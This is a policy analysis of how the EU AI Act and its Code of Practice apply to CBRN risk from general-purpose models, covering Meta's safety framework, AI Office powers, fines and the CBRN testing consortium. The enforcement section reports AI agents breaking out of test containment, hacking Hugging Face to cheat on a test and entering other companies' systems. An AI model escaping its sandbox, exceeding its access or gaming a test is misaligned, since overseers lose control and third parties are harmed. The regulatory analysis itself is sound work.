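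Meta's baseline is less clear. Meta includes a danger only if nobody could bring it about today without general-purpose AI, which suggests a comparison with a world that has no such models. But its definition of uplift studies allows the control group to use "existing AI models". A new model could then look harmless if existing models were already just as dangerous.

Meta's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the Act's. A model between the two thresholds can still fall under Meta's framework, for instance if it is likely to be more capable in biology than Meta's existing models. A model that only matched those existing models could fall outside the framework but still be subject to Article 55.

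#### When Meta would stop

A model reaches Meta's "high" level if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of the threat scenarios, meaning it would be a material factor. For hacking, a model that stays below 75% on every category of simple challenges, with ten attempts at each, is no more than "moderate". For biology and chemistry, Meta mentions comparisons with experts but gives no threshold, so two teams could disagree about a model's level.

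The 2026 version also changed what happens when a model reaches the "critical" risk level. Under its earlier framework, Meta would stop development if it could not reduce the risk. The response is now "develop with mitigations", although development may continue only if the safeguards work. Meta also lowered the threshold for "critical" risk. A model previously reached it only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, but now it is enough that continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. More models could therefore count as critical, but an outright halt has become less likely. Continuing with mitigations is compatible with the Code in principle, since Measure 4.2 also lets a company proceed once it has made the risk acceptable.

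Meta may require little of its safeguards. In its example of release criteria, a model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the questions in BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, and at least 40% under a typical set of attacks. A model could therefore meet both minimums while giving unsafe answers to three in five questions under attack. Not every such answer would help someone build a weapon, and Meta says that it may demand more of a dangerous model and also wants other evidence of robustness. Even so, a 40% minimum is hard to reconcile with the Code's phrase "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure".

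Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of its Muse Spark model built for longer reasoning. Meta could not rule out "high" chemical and biological risk before safeguards, but rated the risk "moderate or lower" once they were in place. The case for offering the model therefore depends on its safeguards, and Appendix 3.3 calls for the broadest and deepest safeguard tests in such cases.

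#### Radiological and nuclear risk

Meta classes radiological and nuclear risk as "emerging" and has set no threshold for either. It argues that the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting the material, not the expertise. This is a fair reason to expect a low nuclear risk, but it has little bearing on radiological weapons. Meta is still discussing with specialists "whether and how" to run tests. Signatories must assess these risks, though they can choose how. A short written assessment of each would take Meta little effort and would fill the most obvious gap between its practice and the Code.

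#### Reports and responsibility

Meta is more open with the public than the Code requires, and more open than Mistral, which signed it. Meta promises to publish a report for each major release, with test results and its reasons for releasing the model, and has done so for Muse Spark, Muse Spark 1.1 and the Contemplating version. However, it promises only to publish "in a timely manner" and may remove trade secrets, whereas signatories normally give the AI Office a Model Report that includes trade secrets by the day of release.

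Meta would also need to explain its division of responsibility. Its Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, is responsible for launching Muse models and must approve each release. He also oversees all testing and safeguards and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, who assesses the models' risks, including whether they could help make a weapon. The Code allows other structures, and Meta has an internal governance team and a board that oversee compliance, but the Code's model arrangement keeps Wang's role and the director's apart.

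## The AI Office's legal powers

The AI Office enforces the AI Act through the powers in Articles 88 to 94 and the fines in Article 101. None of these articles makes it an offence to break the Code. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that has "infringed the relevant provisions of this Regulation", and for CBRN risk the relevant provision is Article 55.

A broken commitment can still serve as evidence. A signatory that never tried to get past its own biology filters has broken Appendix 3.3 of the Code and will struggle to show that it did the adversarial testing that Article 55(1)(a) requires. The AI Office can look for such gaps routinely, because Article 89 gives it the task of monitoring compliance with the Act, and the European Commission (2025) includes adherence to codes of practice in that task.

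Under the Act, the AI Office can open a dialogue or run tests, but only the Commission can request a withdrawal or impose a fine. Since the Office is part of the Commission, this division mainly affects who takes the formal decision.

### When a signatory departs from the Code but is equally safe

If a signatory defines no risk tiers because it gives every model the safeguards it would use for its most dangerous one, it breaks Measure 4.1 but not necessarily Article 55, which doesn't mention tiers. The company can argue that it has mitigated the risk by "alternative adequate means", as a company that never signed would have to. Recital (f) of the Code supports this argument because it welcomes more efficient methods that are at least as safe, but it does not release a signatory from a Measure.

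The argument fails where Article 55 requires a specific process. A provider must evaluate its model and document adversarial testing however safe the model is. If the same company decided that its strict safeguards made CBRN tests pointless and skipped them, it would break the Act even if no user ever got dangerous help. A provider that achieves equal safety can reduce risk in a different way, but it must still evaluate its model and report serious incidents.

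The outcome is less clear when the evidence is evenly balanced. The provider has to demonstrate that its other means of compliance are adequate, but Article 101 allows a fine only when the Commission finds an infringement. A signatory would be wise to disclose and explain the departure in its Model Report, because an unexplained gap that officials discover later will look like negligence.

### How a CBRN case can start

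The AI Office can investigate on its own initiative (recital 162). National market surveillance authorities can also ask the Commission to act if they need its help with their own tasks (Article 88(2), reproduced by Springlex, an online edition of EU laws). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build products on another company's model report suspected infringements of Articles 53 to 55. A biologist who finds a dangerous flaw but sells no such product cannot use this channel.

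The Act's formal warning system is the qualified alert, issued by the Scientific Panel, for which the European Commission has recruited 60 independent AI experts. Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. A reproducible way of getting a particular model to correct a beginner's mistakes with a pathogen would probably satisfy the first ground, but general unease about AI and biology would not. The panel could use the second ground to flag a model whose provider never notified the Commission.

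The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the provider. Article 90 does not give the provider a right to comment before the panel sends it. This is a small disadvantage, because an alert imposes no duty on the provider. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may use its other powers in response, but it does not have to.

### Requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information needed to assess compliance. In a CBRN case, the Commission could ask for the full transcripts of a virology test, the records of a novice trial, or the emails in which managers decided to release the model. The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its own work and the request is proportionate.

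A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what information is required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. The provider can ask for more time under the *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, but it must give reasons before the deadline passes. Lawyers may answer for the provider, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

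The main limit is that officials can only demand information they need, so they can't request a company's whole archive in the hope of finding something. Articles 91 to 93 also don't let the AI Office search a company's offices, so it depends on the company to hand over the right documents. The company can be fined if it doesn't.

Article 91 has no equivalent of the Code's national security exception for Model Reports. If the Commission formally requested the results of a classified test, an American developer might therefore have to risk either an EU fine for withholding them or prosecution in the United States for disclosing them. The Commission would probably accept an unclassified summary, since any fine has to be proportionate.

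### Testing the model

Article 92 allows the AI Office, after consulting the Board, to evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert. The Office does not have to request documents before an evaluation for the second purpose, so this option suits an urgent concern about a model's knowledge of pathogens.

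The Commission can demand access through an API (a connection that lets software send the model questions) or by other technical means, including source code. Article 2 of the procedural regulation extends this to the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. That should include a version of the model without refusals, if one exists. The Commission may also make the provider switch off logging of what testers do, which would help them ask sensitive questions about weapons without leaving a copy on the company's servers.

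Independent experts can do the testing for the Commission. The Commission normally selects them through an open call, but may appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not say that such a contract disqualifies an expert. A strict ban would be hard to apply to CBRN testing, because few people know how to test models for biological risk and many of them have done so for AI companies.

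The provider is entitled to know the request's legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so an inquiry into biology filters would not obviously justify copying unrelated source code. The provider can also object to an expert in writing, with reasons, but cannot veto the appointment.

### Ordering changes, restriction or recall

Under Article 93, the Commission may request three kinds of measure, "where necessary and appropriate":

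- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU;
- measures to mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

These are requests in name only, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

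The first item leaves out Article 55. Read literally, it lets the Commission order a provider to complete its technical documentation, but not to repeat a poor CBRN assessment. The Commission would first have to evaluate the model and find results worrying enough to use the second item. This may be a drafting oversight. Recital 164, in the edition by Springlex, describes requests for measures as a way to enforce the obligations, without excluding any article. But a recital cannot add a power that the article lacks, and the first item still refers only to Articles 53 and 54 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

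Restriction, withdrawal and recall do not expressly require an earlier evaluation. The Commission would still want strong evidence before taking a popular model away from businesses and hospitals, because it would have to defend the measure as necessary. These measures also apply only to the EU market, so a would-be attacker elsewhere could keep using the model, and a contagious pathogen released there could spread to the EU.

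Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during it, such as stronger filters on virology questions, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) compares this with EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding against them. The Commission can reopen proceedings if the commitments fail, the provider breaks them, or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

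Article 94 gives providers further procedural rights, taken from an EU regulation on product safety. RGPD's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* summarises these as the rights to know about the procedure, present arguments and challenge the decision.

#### Urgent cases

The procedural regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. It may do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can use these measures to keep a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the provider appears, at first sight, to have broken the Act.

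The power to order interim measures is probably the most useful one in a CBRN emergency, but also the most open to challenge. Articles 92 and 101 authorise the Commission to lay down detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and neither mentions interim measures. A provider could argue that the regulation created a new power instead of setting out how to use an existing one. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model.

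### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider for four kinds of conduct, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently:

- infringing the Act's rules for general-purpose models, including Article 55;
- failing to answer a request under Article 91, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failing to carry out a measure under Article 93;
- refusing access for an evaluation under Article 92.

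A safe model is therefore no defence for a company that lies to the AI Office about its tests.

The ceiling is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of EUR 500 million. Here are two invented companies, one on each side of that point:

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Fixed amount | Highest possible fine |
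|---|---|---|---|
| EUR 2 billion | EUR 60 million | EUR 15 million | EUR 60 million |
| EUR 200 million | EUR 6 million | EUR 15 million | EUR 15 million |

The maximum fine for the smaller company is 7.5% of its turnover, so the fixed amount is proportionally heavier for small providers. Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed EUR 9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. This assumes that the parent's turnover counts, which Article 101 does not specify. The same question would arise for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

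Christoph also gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or EUR 7.5 million, for failing to provide information or access. However, the European Commission's *Article 101* text sets the same maximum for all four kinds of conduct.

These are maximums. The fine must be proportionate and depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Leaving one appendix out of a Model Report for a week should bring a far smaller fine than selling an untested model for a year. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate for them. Regulators elsewhere use such payments to charge a company for each day it refuses to comply.

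#### How commitments under the Code count

When it sets a fine, the Commission must take into account commitments the provider has made under a code of practice. Article 101 does not specify whether these should lower or raise the fine. In its guidelines, the Commission says only that they may lower it, and it refers to commitments the provider has "implemented", so a company that signs the Code but ignores it can't expect a lower fine.

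Signing the code could count against a company that later breaks it. To impose a fine, the Commission has to show intention or negligence, and a company that promised in writing to do something will find it hard to claim it did not know it should.

#### The right to reply and the Court

The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It also receives the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file unredacted. Hazardous test questions need care at this stage because the regulation has no express exception for material that could help someone make a weapon. However, the right of access does not extend to confidential information or internal documents of the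 Commission or the Scientific Panel.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct was continuing, the period begins when it ends. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, but it normally cannot last more than ten years in total.

A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has unlimited jurisdiction to cancel, reduce or increase it. Article 101 gives the Court this power only over fines. Under the EU treaties, the Court can also annul an unlawful order to withdraw a model, but it cannot replace the order with its own. The Court's most important role for CBRN may be to interpret Article 55, since its interpretation would bind the Commission and every provider, including those that have not signed the Code.

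### A model released without outside testing

Provider B, a hypothetical signatory with a turnover of EUR 2 billion, releases a model that is better at biology than its last one. Provider B's biologists have tested the model thoroughly, but no independent external evaluator has. Provider B explains in its Model Report that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than its predecessor.

The AI Office should first check whether the Code excuses the omission. The claim looks weak if the model's score on a virology benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.60, because Appendix 2.2 disregards only minor gains. Provider B could instead invoke the other exception, saying that it found no qualified evaluator. The Office could then request Provider B's records under Article 91. If there is evidence of an early public call with no suitable replies, the Code would excuse the omission, as long as Provider B had allowed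 for the extra uncertainty.

The Commission has also promised some leniency. Its guidelines acknowledge that the field of external evaluators "is still developing" and that their methods may at first be inconsistent. This helps a company that looked for evaluators and found none, or hired some whose work turned out to be poor, but it should not help Provider B if the records show that Provider B never looked.

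Provider B would then have broken Appendix 3.5. It is less clear whether it has broken the Act, because Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators. The AI Office could argue that evaluation "reflecting the state of the art" now includes independent testing. Provider B could answer that its own tests were just as good, but it has no independent results to support this. The lack of independent results gives the Office a reason to run its own evaluation of the model under Article 92, using outside biologists and a version of the model without refusals.

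If the experts agree with Provider B that the model adds little to the risk, a fine would be hard to justify, since the missing test seems unlikely to have revealed a significant risk. The more sensible result would be a dialogue in which Provider B promised to have its next model tested by outsiders. The Commission can make commitments to mitigate a systemic risk binding, but it is debatable whether a promise about future testing qualifies.

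Suppose the experts find that the model reliably helps novices past mistakes that would have ended their attempt to grow a pathogen. Provider B's biologists had missed this because they never made such mistakes themselves. The Commission would then have the "serious and substantiated concern" it needs to request mitigation, perhaps by limiting detailed virology answers to vetted users. If the filters failed or Provider B refused, the Commission could order the model off the EU market. If the first results were alarming, it might impose an interim ban sooner, because the lack of an outside test would support a prima facie finding and therefore the ban.

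The case for a fine would also be much stronger, because Provider B would have failed to assess a serious risk properly, whatever one thinks of outside testing in general. The maximum would be EUR 60 million. Provider B could point to the commitments it did keep and to how quickly it fixed the problem. The Commission could cite Provider B's signed commitment to Appendix 3.5 as evidence of negligence. The Commission would have the same powers against a company that had never signed, but would have to prove negligence without that commitment.

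## Enforcement since August 2026 and the AI Office's capacity to test for CBRN risk

In its first four months of enforcement, the AI Office publicly used only its mildest power, requesting information. The requests whose subject is known concern copyright, security, outside testing and AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers, and none is known to concern CBRN weapons.

### The first requests for information

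The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. That date fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, gives 29 August, which must be too late because the Euractiv article appeared three days earlier.

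A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received information requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Far fewer seem to have received questions about safety. Euractiv reports that the Commission asked the 30-odd companies about copyright, but that only some developers of the "most advanced" models had to explain their security and safety practices. Mätzler likewise writes that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions on Article 55.

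The Commission did not name the recipients in August. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission has since confirmed requests only to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Virkkunen described three subjects to Euractiv: how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither a person nor an AI can steal a model, how much access they give external evaluators and what they do with safety advice from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In October she added that the security questions cover whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

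The answers could be useful for assessing CBRN risk even if no question mentioned it. The same security measures protect a model from theft whether the thief wants it for hacking or for virology, and a list of the company's external evaluators would show whether any were biologists. The Commission has not published the questions, so the additional ones on Article 55 may have covered CBRN assessments directly.

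The document is titled "Simple request for information", which suggests a mild first step. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment. They used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test they were taking (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

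According to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, officials said on 31 July that both developers had told the Commission about the incidents before telling the public. The officials left open whether they would follow up more formally. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the AI Office sent formal requests because it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

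The Commission confirmed a further round of questions in November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the Scientific Panel has contributed questions since a special meeting on 9 October. The Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

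The Commission has described only requests for information and has not announced proceedings that could lead to a fine, although the press has called its inquiries an "investigation". Borak also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models, but the inquiries reported so far concern only OpenAI and Anthropic.

These cases fall under loss of control and cyber offence, and there is no sign that any of the agents was looking for weapons information. They still matter for CBRN testing. Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, evaluation teams get the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, and Huxiu notes that OpenAI's models misbehaved while their safeguards were reduced. If a model without refusals reached the internet during a virology test, it could post its answers publicly. An inquiry that makes companies improve their test environments would reduce this danger too.

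### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The inquiries raised a legal question that the Act leaves unclear. Article 3(63) excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. If this exemption covered the escaped models, OpenAI and Anthropic may have had no duty under Article 55 to contain them.

Huxiu's commentary sets out the case for the exemption by combining this exclusion with two other definitions. Only a company that places a model on the market is a provider, and placing on the market means supplying the model for the first time for distribution or use in the EU. On this reading, a model that nobody outside the company can use has no provider under the Act, so nobody has to assess it, report incidents involving it or provide cybersecurity for it. Constantin reports that, for this reason, lawyers think the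 Act does not cover testing.

The opposing argument starts with Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Article 52 can require a company to notify the Commission before training ends, so at least one duty can begin before the model is finished. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of the harm they could do.

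Defenders of the exemption can answer each point. The reference to development could mean that a company must look back at how it developed a model it is about to sell. Early notification gives the Commission time to prepare for a release. Recital 97 refers to models with systemic risk, which are by definition general-purpose models, so it may not cover a model that Article 3(63) excludes, and a recital cannot override an article in any case.

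The exemption seems the more natural reading for a model that a company never intends to release. But it covers models only before they reach the market, so it would not help a company running new tests on a model it already sold. This could decide part of the OpenAI case, since Stan identifies one of the two models as Sol, the company's flagship. The Office can also ask about a test that went wrong without settling the dispute, because both companies have other models on the market and a failure in a shared test environment is evidence of how well they protect those models.

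#### What the answer means for biology

Suppose a developer trains a model that is much better at designing viruses than anything on sale, and keeps it for its own researchers.

| How the company uses the model | If duties begin at release | If duties begin during development |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it before a planned release | Article 55 applies from the day of release | Article 55 already applies |
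| Uses it only for internal research | Article 55 does not apply | Article 55 applies |
| Lets vetted laboratories in the EU use it | Article 55 applies, because outsiders have access | Article 55 applies |
| Runs new tests on a model it already sells | Article 55 applies | Article 55 applies |

The second row shows the serious gap. The AI Office might not know that such a model exists, yet an employee could misuse it, a thief could copy it, or a researcher could cause an accident by following its advice. Recital 97 narrows the gap slightly by suggesting that a model used only internally can still fall under the Act if it is essential to a product or service the company sells, or if its use affects people's rights.

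Such a model is realistic. As Huxiu notes, Anthropic initially held back Claude Mythos Preview, which greatly improved people's plans in the company's virology trial.

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, signatories promise not to develop or internally use a model whose CBRN risk they find unacceptable, which is more than the Act requires on the narrow reading. If Article 55 does not apply to the internal model, a signatory that broke this promise would probably not be fined, but it could damage its reputation and lose the Commission's trust.

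Some American states have gone a little further. According to Huxiu, California counts the computation used to retrain a model towards its threshold, and an Illinois law explicitly covers development. Most disclosure duties in these laws still begin with deployment, though assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits reveal some of what happens before then. The EU could close its gap by amending Article 3(63). The Commission could also publish guidelines on how it interprets the exemption, which would be quicker, but the Court of Justice could overrule its interpretation.

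### No public enforcement on CBRN

As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not taken any enforcement step on CBRN risk, such as requesting information specifically about it, evaluating a model's biological abilities or ordering a stronger filter. The AI Office may have asked about the risk in confidence, in the August questions or in its regular contact with signatories.

Four months is a short time, and the summer's incidents gave the Office an obvious place to start. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, but a weak CBRN assessment leaves no such evidence until someone misuses the model. The Office therefore has to find weak assessments by reading Model Reports closely and testing the models itself.

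Three non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, call for this kind of checking in an open letter to EU leaders. In Uuk's summary, the letter argues that the strictest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify evaluation results and other claims. The letter also calls on the Commission to follow its own requests with evaluations and, where needed, fines or removal from the market.

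### Staff and advisers

Stan reported in July that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began. Virkkunen told the European Parliament before August that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The counts of 36 and over 40 may differ because they date from different months or include different people.

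The unit's 36 people are enough to read the Model Reports. If the seven signatories that certainly or probably have a model in the systemic-risk class each released four models a year, the unit would receive 28 reports. Each would cover at least four risks, for a total of at least 112 risk assessments, or about three per person. Repeating the tests behind those assessments would take far more people.

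For CBRN, the safety unit's mix of skills is a bigger concern than the size of its staff. Virkkunen said that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and did not mention biologists or chemists. A security engineer can judge how well a company protects its model weights, but probably cannot tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work.

The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, according to Mätzler. It has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. The whistleblower tool could matter for models that a company never releases, because an employee may be the only person who knows that a biology test went badly.

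A further weakness was that the AI Office could not demand access to models until August 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* described the Commission in talks with OpenAI about access to a model before the Commission had decided which EU bodies would use it. The detailed rules on how the Office demands access entered into force on 10 August (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

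#### The Scientific Panel

The Commission appointed the panel's members on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for two years, and no more than three are nationals of any one country. At least two of them, Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu, specialise in biosecurity.

The panel first met in person on 23 November, when members discussed the scope of their initial work in several areas, including CBRN risk. Its work on CBRN is therefore still being planned, but its part in the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries shows that it can move quickly. It held a special meeting on 9 October, and by late November the Office had sent both companies questions prepared with the panel's input.

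#### Evaluators inside the companies

The Office will hold an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, which give independent evaluators long-term, employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents. The European Commission suggests in its November call for participants that this access could include models used only internally, training data, incident records and advance notice of new training methods.

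For CBRN, embedded evaluators could partly make up for the research exemption. A biologist embedded in a company could notice, months before any Model Report was due, that an unreleased model had become good at virology. But the workshop will only collect opinions, and a company could still refuse to let evaluators in.

Two of the workshop's questions are especially relevant to CBRN. One is how to credit evaluators for work they cannot publish, since many weapons experts have done their best work under secrecy rules. The other is how a report should treat redacted material, for instance by stating whether the missing part affects the conclusions. That would help with the national security redactions that the Code allows in Model Reports, because the Office would at least know when the redacted evidence goes against a report's conclusions.

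### The CBRN testing contract

The Office has hired outside contractors for much of the specialist work. In July 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical help with AI safety in six lots, of which Lot 1 covers CBRN. The non-profit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it had won this lot with SecureBio and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. As subcontractors, GovAI will help with threat models, Nemesys Insights with all four kinds of threat, and Equistamp with test engineering.

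The tender budgeted EUR 1.8 million for the CBRN lot, according to SamuelK (2025) in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*. The value of the signed contract is not public. The EU AI Act Newsletter gives a total of EUR 9.08 million for all six lots, which matches the sum of SamuelK's figures, but a copy of the notice in licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives an estimate of EUR 9.33 million.

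The budget of EUR 1.8 million over three years comes to EUR 600,000 a year, shared by six organisations. If the 153 participants in the novice biology trial by Hong and colleagues had each earned EUR 15 an hour for all 39 four-hour sessions, their time alone would have cost about EUR 360,000, a fifth of the whole budget. The consortium can probably afford one such trial at most, and will have to rely mainly on question sets, expert red-teaming and small studies.

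#### What the consortium has to deliver

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice lists the tasks that the five risk lots share:

- workshops with the AI Office that produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds;
- new evaluation tools that only the Commission can use;
- fitting existing public tests into the same framework;
- a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessments;
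- red-teaming and uplift studies on request;
- regular briefings on new models, incidents and testing methods.

The thresholds could be the most important product, because the Code leaves "significantly" undefined. The Office could use its own scenarios and numbers to show a provider why its risk tiers are too high. The thresholds would not be binding, but a provider would need a good reason to use much looser ones.

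Private tests are useful because published questions may have ended up in a model's training data. If a model did much worse on the Commission's unseen virology questions than on the published ones, officials would have reason to doubt the figures in its Model Report.

SecureBio is responsible for the biological tests. It will adapt established tests, including its own Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for threats they don't cover. It will also check the tests' quality, measure how well human experts do on them, and build software so that the Office can run them the same way on each new model. This is SecureBio's second large government contract for such work, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

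The plans for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are much vaguer. None of SecureBio's tasks covers them, and the announcements name no tests for them. Nemesys Insights is the only member with stated expertise in all four domains. The Commission could ask a government laboratory in France, the EU's only nuclear-armed state, to check a proxy test for nuclear risk.

#### Timetable and results

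FAR.AI announced the three-year award on 2 February 2026, so the work should run until about early 2029. Its newsletter, *From Discovery to Deployment*, describes the plan for the first year, which is to identify how advanced models could increase CBRN risks and test whether proposed safeguards reduce them.

No results are public so far. The test questions and the most detailed scenarios should stay secret, since they would help both attackers and developers. The Office could still publish how many models it has tested, which of the four domains the tests cover and how it chose its thresholds, so that outside scientists could judge whether the spending is producing useful evidence.

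### Contractors who also work with developers or advise on the rules

Several members of the consortium have other roles that could affect their judgement. FAR.AI, for example, has red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-5. *From Discovery to Deployment* mentions this work but doesn't say who paid for it. If the Office asked FAR.AI to test a later OpenAI model, it could be tempted to be lenient with a possible future client, or to defend its earlier conclusions. However, FAR.AI openly criticised some companies' defences in its AI Security Leaderboard, which suggests it isn't afraid of upsetting developers.

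SecureBio is more closely involved in developers' own safety work. Developers have used its lists of dangerous topics when designing models, Anthropic uses virology tests that SecureBio helped to create, and Meta uses SecureBio's BioTIER test as an example of a release criterion. SecureBio may therefore have to tell the Commission whether a model that avoids the topics on its own list is safe, or whether its own test still predicts real danger. A scientist from outside the consortium should review both judgements.

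Some of the consortium's organisations also advise on the rules, which creates a different conflict of interest. GovAI has proposed how signatories should report biological risk and test their safeguards, and more standardised testing could mean more work for organisations like those in the consortium. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI also sit on the Scientific Panel, which discussed evaluations and CBRN risk in November. The panel advises on evaluation methods, so the two men could help decide what counts as a good test while their organisations are being paid to build one. There is a similar overlap in the lot for sociotechnical risks, which Technopolis Group now works on after helping the Office prepare the Code.

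The Commission has some protection against these conflicts. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, and the panel's founding rules call for public declarations of interest (EUR-Lex). The Commission publishes the declarations with the members' biographies. It must also consider recent contracts when it appoints independent experts, but it is less clear whether this check applies to a contractor that only designs the test or sets the threshold.

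The field is too small for a ban on everyone with ties to developers to be practical, but a narrower rule would cause little disruption. Contractors could publish a list of the AI companies they have worked for, and the Office could keep each contractor away from evaluations of a recent client's models. The consortium has six organisations, so another member could usually take over the test. Panel members could leave the room when the panel discusses their own organisation's work for the Office.
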